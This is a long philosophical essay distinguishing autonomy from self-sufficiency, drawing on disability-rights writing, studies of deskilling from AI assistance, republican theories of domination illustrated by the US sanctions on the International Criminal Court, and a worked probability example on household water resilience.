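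The philosophers' stories have a version of the same problem. A reader who judges that something is missing from the life of the woman whose family arranges everything is also reporting what she herself values. Her judgement has some advantages over a price named in a laboratory, because she has thought about why the woman's life might be worse and can be argued out of her view. But the person naming the price had something to lose. The reader is also judging a whole life, while the price is for control over a choice in an experiment. Bartling and colleagues cite Nozick's idea that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans, but choosing 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't shape a life. If autonomy is valuable mainly over a whole life, as the dental example suggested, the students were paying for something that had hardly any value in the laboratory, even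 if they were right to want it elsewhere.

Evidence about psychological needs avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what people value. *Healthy universities*, a study of university employees, reports an earlier finding that satisfying these needs is equally associated with well-being across cultures, however strongly people value those needs. If that is right, autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense may be good even for people who care little about it, so Jenny, who wants someone else to run her life, could be wrong about what is good for her.

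But the theory counts autonomy as a need because of what happens to people who have it or lack it. Vitamin C meets a similar standard, and it is good only as a means. A defender of intrinsic value could answer that living by one's own judgment is part of well-being, not one of its causes, but the correlations would be the same in either case.

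## Needing help and governing oneself

Someone can be independent without being autonomous, like a man who is too ashamed to ask for help. People who worry about technology often treat the two as the same. They argue that we no longer run our own lives because hardly anyone could get through a winter without the power grid, but this follows only if governing oneself requires self-sufficiency.

### Four lives

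A hermit who wants solitude leaves her city job, moves to a remote valley and grows all her own food. A serf also grows all his household's food, but his lord decides where he lives, how many days a week he works in the lord's fields and whether his daughter may marry. Ruth has a muscle disease and can't wash, dress or cook without help. She employs four assistants, whom she chose and trained, and with their help she works as an architect and goes out most evenings. Edith lives in a nursing home that keeps her clean, warm and well fed, but the staff decide when she gets up, what she eats and who may visit her.

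The hermit has both self-sufficiency and autonomy, and Edith has neither, which may be why people tend to confuse the two. But Ruth governs her life as fully as most people do, though she couldn't manage a single morning alone, so self-sufficiency isn't necessary for autonomy. The serf feeds his household without help but governs very little of his life, so it isn't sufficient either.

The serf is self-sufficient even though he needs the lord's permission to use the land, because the lord supplies nothing that the household would miss. If the lord and his steward died tomorrow, the serf would go on farming and have more to eat. A person can also be self-sufficient without being autonomous when there is no lord. Raz's hounded woman feeds and defends herself on her island without anyone's help, but the animal that hunts her leaves her no time for a life of her own.

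The hermit's autonomy doesn't come from growing her own food. If a landslide closed the valley for good, she would be as self-sufficient as before, but she could no longer change her mind and go back to the city. Even if she never wanted to, she would have lost the option that made her solitude a continuing choice.

Ruth and Edith need about the same amount of help, and Edith may need less, but Ruth decides what her helpers do and Edith doesn't. If Edith had asked the staff to arrange her days because she was tired of arranging them, she too would be governing herself, at least as long as she could take the job back. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress write in their standard textbook of medical ethics, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that autonomous choice is "a right, not a duty of patients".

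### Control over one's help

Disabled people turned cases like Ruth's into a political argument. The independent living movement grew up in the 1970s and 1980s, when many disabled people were struggling to leave institutions or stay out of them. Its members said they wanted independence. Critics could reply that people who need help to get out of bed will never have it, so the movement explained what it meant by the word.

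Adolf Ratzka, a leading figure in the independent living movement in Sweden, explains in *What is Independent Living* (2003) that disabled people demand the choices and control over everyday life that their brothers, sisters and neighbours take for granted, such as going to the local school and using the same bus. He writes that independent living does not mean wanting to do everything alone or needing nobody. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities adopted a similar definition in 2017, and warned against reading independence as only the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. Its examples of everyday choices include whether to go to bed late and whether to have a tablecloth and candles on the table, small matters that Edith does not decide for herself.

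The British campaigner Simon Brisenden went a step further in his "Charter for Personal Care", which the Independent Living Institute quotes. He wrote that independent people control their lives but need not perform every task themselves, and that independence "is created by having assistance when and how one requires it". On this view, Ruth's assistants give her independence rather than compensate for its absence. The State of Minnesota's *The Independent Living Movement* adds that people must be allowed to fail. Ruth may hire someone lazy and learn to ask better questions at the next interview. Edith's nursing home never lets her make decisions, which protects her from such mistakes.

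Brisenden uses "independence" to mean something close to autonomy in everyday life. Someone who prefers the older meaning can object that he has only changed the subject, since Ruth still can't dress herself. But the movement also argues that independence in Brisenden's sense matters more than doing things unaided. In a well-known example from its literature, one person takes two hours to dress alone and then stays at home, while another gets dressed in fifteen minutes with an assistant and goes to work. Anyone who would rather be the second person values something more than dressing without help.

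Researchers who design devices for disabled people have been slow to absorb this. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, analysed 90 papers from 2011 to 2025 on the social side of assistive technology. They found that the papers frequently equated autonomy with independence, so that "autonomous" use of a device often meant use without another person's help. One project gave children a smartwatch to help them manage their daily goals. The designers assumed that children move only from managing with a parent to managing alone, and the watch reduced the parents' part even when the children liked managing their goals together with them.

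The papers also tended to overlook reliance on things. A powered wheelchair lets its user cross town without a companion, but only if there are paved roads, electricity and someone to repair the chair. Replacing an assistant with a machine exchanges one kind of dependence for another, though it looks like progress towards independence if we count only help from people. The user may have excellent reasons to make the exchange, such as privacy at bath time, or good reasons to refuse it. Some wheelchair users told researchers that using a device was more trouble than it was worth and that they would rather have a carer do the job.

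Jang and colleagues propose replacing the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" They add that someone forced by others to cope alone can have independence without autonomy, which is roughly the serf's position. Their study shows that confusing the two can affect the design of a product. It can't show how widespread the confusion is, because one researcher picked the 90 papers from a collection of 605 by reading titles and abstracts, looking for papers that discussed independence and mutual reliance in depth.

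### Learning to run one's own life

The discussion so far has treated needing help as compatible with autonomy. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that we couldn't become autonomous without depending on others. He complains that moral philosophers have usually written as if everyone were a healthy adult, and have mentioned sick and disabled people mainly as recipients of healthy adults' kindness. Yet everybody starts life helpless, most people end it needing care, and many need a great deal in between.

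In MacIntyre's account, a child has to learn to stand back from what she wants and ask whether it is good for her. She learns this from people who look after her whether or not she is clever or charming. Adults still need others, because we make mistakes about facts and like our own reasons too much, and a friend can notice this more easily than we can. MacIntyre therefore criticises Aristotle's great-souled man, who enjoys giving benefits but is ashamed to receive them, for forgetting that he needed other people's help to become able to give.

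Feminist philosophers reached similar conclusions by another route. Some distrusted the ideal of autonomy altogether. Sarah Hoagland called it "a thoroughly noxious concept" because she thought it encourages us to see connections with other people as limits. Others replied that the critics had confused autonomy with independence. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected essays that take this view in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relational accounts focus on how each of a person's ties affects her ability to pursue her goals, since some ties strengthen it and others get in the way. Edith's tie to her son gives her more say over her life if he argues with the staff until they let her choose her own bedtime, and less if he tells them she has always been difficult.

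These philosophers disagree about whether anyone can give up all relationships. Marilyn Friedman holds that a person could autonomously choose to be a hermit, although that person would have learned from family and society how to choose. Others answer that nobody can opt out of relationships completely, and Anne Donchin illustrates this with genetic testing. A woman who learns that she carries an inherited disease has also learned something about her sisters' risk, even if she hasn't spoken to them for years. Donchin concludes that the meaning of autonomy includes a social component.

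The genetic example doesn't seem to support so strong a conclusion. It shows that our decisions affect people we didn't choose to be related to, and that their bodies and decisions affect us. The hermit could still run her own life. Solitude may be bad for her judgement, as MacIntyre would expect, but that would make company a means to governing oneself well, which doesn't require changing the definition of autonomy.

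Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) raises a harder problem for the independent living movement. Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, doesn't speak and needs care all day. No arrangement of assistants would let her direct her life as Ruth does, so the ideal of controlling one's own help can't explain what we owe her. Kittay argues that Sesha has a claim to care because she, like everyone else, is some mother's child. If this is right, autonomy can't be the only thing that makes a life matter, and a good nursing home would still owe Edith kindness if she lost the ability to decide anything.

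Kittay also considers the person who does the caring. Someone who looks after a child like Sesha can't easily earn a living at the same time, so she comes to depend on others too. Kittay argues that society should support carers as a doula supports a new mother, by looking after her so that she can look after the baby. The same concern applies in Ruth's household. When Ruth controls her help, she controls people, and the assistant who arrives at six in the morning also has a life to run. Decent pay and fixed hours take away a little of Ruth's control, but that is reasonable for the sake of her assistants' autonomy.

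### Doing it oneself

Doing things oneself may still be valuable. People who think it is worth a great deal usually cite the American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson. Most of his "Self-Reliance" (1841) is about thinking for oneself despite pressure from neighbours, churches and one's own past opinions, and Ruth could be as self-reliant in that sense as anyone. But Emerson also admires practical versatility. He thinks a country lad who farms, peddles, keeps a school and edits a newspaper is worth a hundred "city dolls". He also thinks inventions weaken their users. He writes that civilised man "has built a coach, but has lost the use of his feet", and owns a fine Geneva watch but can't tell the time by the sun.

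Matthew Crawford, who has a doctorate in political philosophy and repairs motorcycles for a living, makes a more detailed case in *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009). A mechanic has to pay close attention to the engine, because his opinions don't affect whether it starts and he can't talk his way out of a bad repair. Crawford thinks this teaches people to see things as they are and gives them a well-founded pride in what they can do. He objects to products that keep owners from inspecting or maintaining them, such as cars without a dipstick, whose drivers wait for a warning light instead of checking the oil.

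Crawford's argument may explain why the students in France and Japan paid to carry out their own decisions, and it suggests that their preference can be a sensible one. But the goods he describes are skill, knowledge of real things and achievement, and self-reliance matters because it is the way to get them. Nobody achieves a repair by paying for it. On this account, self-reliance has value for its own sake only where the task gives a person something to be good at. Mending a motorcycle does, and for most adults doing up a shirt doesn't. (A man relearning to do up his shirt after a stroke may be prouder of it than of anything he did at work, so the value also depends on who is doing it.)

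This is a case for doing some things oneself. Each person has to choose which, and Ruth has put her effort into architecture. The argument doesn't extend to self-sufficiency, since a motorcycle workshop needs parts from distant factories and plenty of advice from older mechanics. Crawford himself ends by describing people as dependent on one another.

### Losing the skill

Emerson's remark about the coach also suggests one way help can do harm. Someone who stops doing a thing may become unable to do it. Often this matters little, because the help is always there. But losing the ability reduces her autonomy if the help fails, or if she wants to stop using it and can't.

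She may also lose the ability to judge her helper, which affects her autonomy even if the help never fails. Ruth can tell whether the tea is too hot and whether the assistant has parked the van safely. A man who hands his savings to an adviser, however, might over twenty years forget what a fee is. He can still dismiss the adviser, but he no longer knows enough to tell when he should.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised experiments in which people solved fraction problems with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning. On three further problems, people who had used it solved 57 per cent, against 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. This comparison exaggerated the effect because the researchers excluded people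 who did badly in the first part, which removed more weak solvers from the group working alone. When the researchers tested ability beforehand instead, the figures were 71 and 77 per cent.

The type of help seemed to matter. In the better-designed experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without a chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. But they chose how to use the chatbot, so perhaps the people who asked for answers cared less about fractions, especially since their pay didn't depend on getting anything right. A quarter of an hour is too short to lose a skill, so these people probably missed out on practice instead, and some also seem to have lost patience with working things out.

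Doctors with decades of experience make a better test. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced a program which marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without the program, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

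Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the program become less motivated and less focused without it. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the later period, doctors using the program found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. If the program helps at all, the most likely explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

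Other studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar program. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using the program and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference well within chance. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the program. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, not reliably different from where they started.

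Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the program away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect might therefore be a lapse of attention that passes once the program has gone. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the findings from a single centre that equipped half its examination rooms with such a program. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years, although the program was in use in the equipped rooms throughout. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve with practice, which could hide a small loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with such a program did better colonoscopies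 later, though the study included only six doctors.

These studies provide some evidence that help can make people careless in the short run, but little evidence that experienced doctors forget how to spot polyps. None of them included doctors who had used a program for ten years or had never worked without one.

### What replaces a lost skill

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as a remedy for poor memory. Thamus answers that writing will weaken memory, because people who rely on it will stop exercising their own, and that they will seem to know a great deal while mostly knowing nothing. Socrates adds that a reader who asks a text what it means only gets the same words back.

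Thamus was probably right that writing weakens memory, though Plato evidently saw some use in writing, since he wrote the story of Thamus down. Xenophon mentions an Athenian, Niceratus, whose father made him learn all of Homer by heart, and few readers of Homer could now recite a page. But readers can compare two versions of a story line by line, or follow a proof too long to hold in the head, and these abilities seem worth more than the one they replaced. The same reply applies to many other lost skills. People who use calculators are slower at long division, but they can spend the time they save on harder mathematics.

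The reply is weaker if the new skill depends on the old one. Emerson's man with the Geneva watch can't tell the time by the sun, but he can check his watch against the church clock. Writing makes checking easier, because a person who can read a contract can check what others tell her better than a person who has to remember it. But a doctor who could no longer find polyps unaided couldn't tell which ones the program had missed. That is why Thamus's second complaint, that people would seem wise without being so, is the more serious one.

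It is less serious for the patient, who never could find polyps. People often rely on experts whose work they cannot judge directly, and use second opinions and published results instead. These substitutes work only if some of the experts can still judge independently of the tool. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a worry that weaker decision-making skills could leave people unable to oversee AI systems in critical sectors, though it calls this highly speculative. It also describes a modest precaution, "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff rely too heavily on a system.

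Not everyone has to keep every skill. A family that connects to mains water can safely forget how to mend a pump, as long as someone who doesn't work for the water company still knows how to test the water.

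## When dependence puts people in another's power

A family that connects to the water mains should also ask whether the water company could cut off its supply. The company may have that power without ever using it, and this may matter even if the family has clean water every day for fifty years.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguishes dependence on things from dependence on people in *Emile* (1762), his book on education. Dependence on things, he says, comes from nature and "does no injury to liberty", while dependence on people comes from society and corrupts both masters and slaves. Emile's tutor therefore lets the boy fall over and go without things, but never gives him orders. Rousseau thinks children can bear the nature of things but not another person's ill will. A child who is told there is no more of something will accept it unless he suspects a lie.

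Dependence on a power grid is partly dependence on things, since a grid is made of wires and turbines that a storm can bring down. It is also dependence on people, who decide which streets to connect, what to charge and, in a shortage, which districts lose power first. A customer whose supplier disconnects him after a quarrel is subject to another person's ill will, unlike one cut off by a storm, who is in the same position as the child told that there is none left.

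Rousseau's remedy for dependence on people was law. If no human power could break the laws, he says, depending on people would become like depending on things. On that view, people can rely on the electricity grid without being in the power of those who run it, provided the rules about who gets electricity are firm enough.

### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to explain what is wrong with depending on people. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from the Roman word for the relation between a master and a slave. A slave whose master is kind or lazy may do as he likes all day, but he still isn't free, because he needs the master's permission, even if the master always gives it.

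On Pettit's account, someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, replace it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, say), mislead you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you in that choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never use it. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects what Pettit calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a good life in your society, such as managing your own affairs, communicating with others and getting material resources. People have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye, with no good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

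The basic liberties change with technology. A Roman could lead a free life without electricity, but hardly anyone in a modern city could.

Pettit calls this kind of freedom "independency", meaning that you don't depend on another's will. He avoids "independence" because it suggests independence of everything, which is self-sufficiency. A household on the mains can have independency without self-sufficiency if nobody is able to cut it off at will. If somebody is able to, the household with the well has an advantage even if no cut-off ever happens. That explains why some readers may still have preferred the well after setting aside their worries about burst pipes. But the well's advantage is instrumental, since a good law could secure the same independency for households on the mains.

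### Two suppliers

The political theorist Frank Lovett argues in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* that societies should arrange their institutions to minimize avoidable domination, which requires a way to tell how much of it there is. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, draws on Lovett's conditions for domination, three of which help in comparing suppliers: the weaker party would find it unreasonably hard to leave, the other party has more power, and nothing checks how it uses that power.

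A household can't easily leave its water company, because only one set of pipes runs down the street and it would have to dig a well or move. A student who keeps a few photographs with a cloud provider, a company that rents out storage, email and software on its own computers, might be able to leave in an afternoon. A firm that keeps its financial accounts, records and staff email there might need a year, which it won't have if the provider suspends its account.

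Both suppliers have far more power than any one customer. Lovett has since dropped this condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he changed his mind because of Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally matched gunslingers in a place without law. Either can kill the other at any moment, so each seems to be at the other's mercy although neither is stronger. (Two countries that could each cripple the other with trade restrictions are in a similar position.)

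The biggest difference is in the rules. In England and Wales, the law requires water companies to supply homes and, since 1999, has forbidden them to cut off a household for not paying its bill. A regulator also limits their prices. Suppose, by contrast, that the cloud provider's terms let it suspend any account it believes has broken its rules, without notice or appeal. The household needs water far more than the student needs the photographs, and it has fewer alternatives, but its supplier has much less power over it. People can therefore depend heavily on a supplier and be subject to little domination, and for a service they can't leave, the rules matter most.

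Lovett and Pettit disagree about what kind of rules reduce domination. In his earlier work, Lovett held that public, reliably enforced rules do so even if the people subject to them had no say in writing them. He accepted that apartheid in South Africa might cease to count as domination if its officials kept strictly to explicit rules, though he thought it would still be oppressive. Pettit holds that people subject to a power are dominated unless they have some control over it. Most readers will probably side with Pettit about apartheid.

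The same disagreement arises over the cloud provider if it publishes detailed terms and applies them consistently. Customers are better off because they know what to avoid, but the provider can rewrite the terms next month, and no rule governs how it does so. The water company would also struggle to meet Pettit's standard, because a household has only one vote among millions over the laws that bind the company. Still, members of the household can vote, campaign and take the company to court. A cloud provider's customers abroad may not be able to do any of this.

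### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, US President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes. The United States accuses the court of exceeding its powers by pursuing officials of non-member countries, including Israel and the United States. According to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

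Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* recounts the Associated Press's report that Microsoft had blocked Khan's account. Microsoft told Danish media that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". The two versions are compatible on the main facts, since the court could keep its service while Khan lost his. They leave open who decided to disconnect him, which was still in dispute according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

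Who cut Khan off matters less to the question of domination than it might seem, because either way the cause was an order from a government that neither he nor the court could influence. On Pettit's account, that government's power over the court's American suppliers was objectionable even before anyone used it. Microsoft may have wanted only to keep its customer, but a supplier's good will doesn't protect people if someone else can give the supplier orders. The US government would say that the court itself claims power over people who never agreed to it. Even if that complaint is justified, the court's officials have no control over the power that the US government exercises over them through sanctions.

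Khan found another email provider, so in one respect he lost little. Pettit counts two ways of doing something as a single option if the difference between them doesn't matter to the person. On this view, if Khan only wanted to write to people, Outlook and Proton Mail were a single option.

It became harder to change suppliers as the sanctions grew. By August 2026 they covered nine of the court's 18 judges and both deputy prosecutors, as reported by Corder (2026), in *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president*. The court tried to prepare. According to The News International's *ICC ‘buffered’ itself against US sanctions, deputy prosecutor says* (2026), the deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan said in September that it was ready to insulate itself against sanctions on the whole institution. But CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how ProcoliX,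 a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its work for the court for fear of the United States. (The Russian state agency TASS reported that Microsoft had left too, according to Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026), but it relied on the word of one defence lawyer.)

On 9 October the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reports that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies, financial services and the dollar, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. The European Union could respond with its "blocking statute", which would forbid European companies to comply. That is a remedy of Rousseau's kind, because a supplier legally required to continue is less free to drop a customer. It wouldn't remove the danger, though, since a European bank that obeyed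 the statute could still lose its American business.

### Feeding oneself, or having a thousand customers

People can make it easier to leave a supplier by supplying themselves or by having so many suppliers that none of them matters much.

The British anthropologist James Woodburn described the first way in "Egalitarian Societies" (1982), an essay on six hunter-gatherer peoples in Africa and Asia, including the Hadza of Tanzania, with whom he had lived. A Hadza adult could gather plants, hunt and collect water without asking anyone's permission, and could leave a camp at any time without losing a livelihood. All the men had lethal weapons, which made bullying risky. Woodburn thought that this direct access to food, water and weapons, and the freedom to leave, left people with little power over one another.

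The Hadza did need each other, but Woodburn found that they didn't depend on *particular* people. They shared the meat of large animals widely, and a hunter who brought home a zebra gained no lasting hold over those who ate it. Woodburn contrasted them with farmers, herders and others who put in work long before they get anything back. A man who has sown a field can't walk away before the harvest, and he needs other people to respect his claim to the crop.

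This limits what a household can gain from growing its own food. The serf fed his family without help, yet his lord ruled him, because the serf couldn't take the field with him if he left. Providing for themselves frees people from domination if they can do it without anyone's permission and can take the means with them or easily find them elsewhere. A household can use a garden well without permission only as long as nobody can take the garden. The Hadza have since lost much of their land to farmers and herders, and their equality with one another did not protect them.

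Adam Smith described the second way in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In a country with little trade, a great landowner has nothing to spend his surplus on except feeding people, and those he feeds have to obey him. Once merchants offer him diamond buckles, he buys those instead and dismisses his followers. His money provides only a small part of the buckle-maker's living. A tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is obliged to all of them, Smith says, but "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them".

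In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that city people depend on far more suppliers than villagers did but are remarkably independent of each one, because money lets them replace any supplier with another. Money can also give more freedom to people who still have a lord. A peasant who owes his lord honey must keep bees, but one who owes money can earn it by raising whatever he likes.

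Having many suppliers reduces a buyer's dependence on each one only if the suppliers can replace each other. A bakery that buys flour from ten mills depends very little on any one of them. If it also needs one firm's yeast, another's oven parts and a third's payment software, each of those firms can stop the baking, and every additional supplier of that kind makes the bakery more vulnerable. Complex technological systems usually contain both kinds of dependence, so the number of suppliers a company has is a poor measure of its independence.

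The suppliers must also not act together or answer to the same power. The court could replace one email company with another, but a Dutch company and an American one both had reason to fear the US Treasury. Similarly, *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that workers are dominated even when they can easily leave any one firm. A worker with many possible employers still has to please one of them if she has no other way to make a living.

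Few city households could sink their own well, and nobody will lay many competing water mains under one street, so the law has to protect water customers.

### Everyone could gang up on you

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that if Pettit is right about domination, nobody can escape it. Pettit holds that groups as well as individuals can dominate, and that a mere power to interfere is enough. But your neighbours could always band together against you, as could all the electricity workers in the country or any other collection of people large enough to overpower you. If that possibility amounts to domination, the family with the well is no better off than the household on the mains, because the neighbours could fill in the well.

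Pettit replies that a dominating group could form even though no existing group is able to interfere. A group has power over you only if its members know that they could act together. His example is a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a customer who walks in if each knows that the others would back him up in telling the customer to leave. If none of them knew this, the customer would be in danger of domination but not yet dominated.

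Kolodny answers that ignorance isn't an external constraint on the group, and that its members are likely to find out what they could do. Pettit grants the second point, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise. Suppose a software firm's files contain a password that would shut down a hospital's computers, and nobody at the firm knows it is there. On Pettit's view, the firm begins to dominate the hospital when an employee opens the file. That sounds odd, because nothing in the hospital has changed, but we can say that the hospital was insecure all along and acquired a possible master only then. So Pettit's reply seems to avoid the conclusion that domination is everywhere. It does imply that well-organised electricity workers may dominate a city unless some rule or agreement restrains them, but that is plausible, and many countries restrict strikes in essential services.

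Critics also worry about people who need care. Ruth's assistants could hurt her any morning, since she can't get out of bed without them. If being physically able to hurt someone were enough for domination, all care would involve it, however kind the carer. A better test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether someone can interfere without risking punishment or other penalties. Ruth can dismiss an assistant and call the police. Edith, in her nursing home, may have nobody to complain to except the manager who made the rules.

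Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about inferiority, that is, about ranking below another person in a hierarchy. He thinks it makes no sense to say that an individual ranks below a collective body. His view therefore fits a bullying landlord better than a water company. A customer who fears disconnection usually feels that the company could do as it liked with her, not that she is inferior to it, so Pettit's account of her complaint is more natural.

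### Droughts and threats

Someone might accept all this and still ask why losing one's water to a company should be worse than losing it to a drought. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall presses the point with an example about parking. A stranger tells you that your car will probably get damaged if you leave it in a certain spot. You take this for a threat, then learn he was warning you about building work overhead. You no longer have any reason to resent him, but you still can't safely park there.

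Wall even gives a reason to think that the warning restricts you more than the threat. We have some reason to resist an unjust threat rather than give in, but no reason to resist falling bricks. He also thinks that acting on one's own will matters more for autonomy than avoiding subjection to somebody else's, and circumstances can also prevent people from acting on their own will. This counts against Rousseau's claim that dependence on things does no injury to liberty, since having nobody to blame does not make Raz's man in the pit any freer.

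Wall still thinks losing an option to an unjust threat is a little worse than losing it to bad luck, because the threat also affects the options that remain. You now choose among them subject to someone else's power. This effect is strong if the threat comes from a husband or an employer and very weak if it comes from a passing stranger. Wall thinks it almost disappears in dealings with the government of a large modern country, which most people know only impersonally. He agrees, though, that wrongful interference also gives people a grievance.

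Wall is right that a family gains little by leaving an unreliable company for a well that dries up every August. But his view of impersonal power seems too relaxed. People can't provoke a drought or appease it by what they say. A judge who lives on a flood plain can decide a case as the law requires without making a flood more likely. If her ruling could lead officials she has never met to block her bank account, she needs courage to decide the case the same way. Unlike bad luck, power over what people need can therefore affect their unrelated choices. Wall could call this part of the shadow, but then the shadow of a distant government can be very long.

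### Power that nobody seems to hold

So far every threat has come from some person or organisation. Pettit and Lovett think domination always does, but other philosophers disagree. American labour reformers in the nineteenth century complained that workers without land or tools had to find a boss, even if no particular boss had power over them before they signed a contract. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls this position "structural domination".

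Pettit's defenders reply that such structures make it possible for agents to dominate others but don't dominate anyone themselves. Dorothea Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, thinks that defining domination as a bare capacity to interfere covers too many cases. The encyclopedia article explains her point with a runaway slave who robs a slave-owner. The slave briefly has the power to kill the owner, but it would be strange to say that he dominates him when the whole society treats the slave as property. Pettit, however, accepts that a mugger can dominate his victim for as long as the opportunity lasts.

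The dispute is partly about a word, but it affects where people look for a remedy. A driver who can park only by using a smartphone app may have a dozen phones to choose from and several apps, and no maker of either has any hold over her in particular. If domination needs a dominator, her complaint is only about inconvenience or unfairness. If it doesn't, she can say that she is unfree because she has to deal with one of these companies. Either way, a council that keeps a coin machine solves her problem, and a law that restrained each company separately wouldn't. (It also shows that calls to abandon such technology need a better answer than that nobody has to buy it.)

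Software makes the question sharper, because a program can give orders without having a will. In some warehouses, programs set workloads, cut the hours of workers who fall short and may dismiss them, and the workers usually have no way to challenge the result. Under Rousseau's distinction, this might seem to be dependence on things. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) summarises an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated government could reduce domination. They argue that programs can't be masters because they have no intentions. Programs also leave officials less discretion, and hunger and pride don't affect them as they do officials. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise, the program may carry out the will of the people who made it.

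Hamilton applies Pettit's idea to advertising and social media. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window in case ring advertisements appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him. This is a weak case, since a gossiping jeweller could have the same effect, and Pettit allows that we don't need protection against trivial penalties. Hamilton's political case is stronger. The people who run the platforms can influence what millions of voters see, and national governments struggle to hold them to account because the companies work across borders and change their products faster than regulators can act. Hamilton concludes that people need ways to hold both the programs and their developers accountable.

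Rousseau recommended something like this. Emile's tutor never gives orders, but he secretly arranges the boy's surroundings so that the lessons seem to come from the world itself. "There is no subjection so complete", Rousseau writes, "as that which preserves the forms of freedom". Emile thinks he depends only on things, but he also depends on the tutor, who can rearrange them whenever he likes. The warehouse workers are in the same position if a manager can change the program's targets overnight. They would come closer to depending on a thing if the targets were public, no one could change them without the workers' agreement, and somebody had to answer when a worker said the program had made a mistake.

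## Self-sufficiency and resilience in households and countries

Good laws can keep a family out of the power of the people who run its water supply, but the family can still go without water if a pump breaks. Resilience is the ability to keep needs met when a source of supply fails. Many people want a household or country to be self-sufficient because they think this makes it resilient, but often it doesn't.

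### One well or two suppliers

A household can be completely self-sufficient in water but not very resilient. If its only source is its own well, and the well fails in 5 per cent of weeks because the pump breaks or the water table drops, the family goes without water for two or three weeks a year.

The household next door has no well. It buys water from a piped supplier and a tanker firm, each of which also fails in 5 per cent of weeks. If the failures are independent, both suppliers fail together in 0.25 per cent of weeks (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), or about once in eight years. This household depends entirely on other people for its water, but it runs out a twentieth as often as the family with the well.

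However, failures are seldom fully independent. Suppose that in 1 per cent of weeks a long power cut stops both the company's pumps and the pumps that fill the tankers, and that in all other weeks the two suppliers fail as before. The chance of a dry week is now 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0025), or about 1.25 per cent. That is five times the earlier figure, and the power cut accounts for four-fifths of it. A third supplier who needs the same electricity would hardly help, since the chance would still be just over 1 per cent. A well with a hand pump would help much more, because it works in a power cut. With only the main and a well that fails in 5 per cent of weeks, the chance of a dry week falls to about 0.3 per cent.

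A well can be very useful to a household that also has mains water because it fails for different reasons, not because the family owns it. If the well and the water company's reservoir fill from the same rain, a drought may empty both. A tank that holds a week's water also helps. The family can fill it from the mains, and it covers any interruption shorter than a week, whatever the cause.

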